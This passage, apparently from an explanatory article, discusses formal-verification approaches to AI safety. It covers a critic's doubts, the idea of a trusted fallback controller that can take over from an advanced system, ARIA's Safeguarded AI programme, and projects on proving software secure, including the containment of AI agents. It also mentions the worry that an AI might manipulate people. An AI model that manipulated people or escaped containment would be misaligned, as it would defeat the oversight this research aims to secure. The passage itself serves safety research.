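Dickson expects guarantees to cover short periods at best. The defenders reply that short periods can be enough if a simple, trusted controller can take over. The verifier then only has to prove that the advanced system stays in states from which the simple controller can recover, which may require looking just two steps ahead. This approach suits a power grid, where operators can usually return to a known safe state, but not outputs that nobody can take back, such as published instructions for a weapon.

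The defenders themselves limit the programme to fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. They do not expect it to produce safe chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. A commenter on the same essay asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology. A model that allowed every possible human reaction would be sound, but it could never prove that an AI system will not manipulate someone. The strongest guarantees are therefore available where people can already write most of the specification. For other tasks, developers use reward models and learned critics.

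### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI can deliver economic benefits in business- and safety-critical fields. The plan included funding a dedicated team to develop the machine learning that the method would need.

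ARIA stopped the selection of that team shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) later explained that frontier models were improving so fast that many of the required capabilities would probably arrive anyway. This counts against Dickson's prediction that AI would help too late, at least for writing software and proofs. He had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, and his doubts were mainly about world models and specifications.

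Nora Ammann has since succeeded David Dalrymple as programme director. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA is shifting the programme towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, and plans to turn the programme's tools into open infrastructure. ARIA is also funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

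These projects avoid much of the difficulty with learned specifications because a program's source code is already a formal object, so a proof about it does not need a generator or a learned model of the road. People still have to write down what "secure" means, and a real chip can behave differently from its formal description. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.
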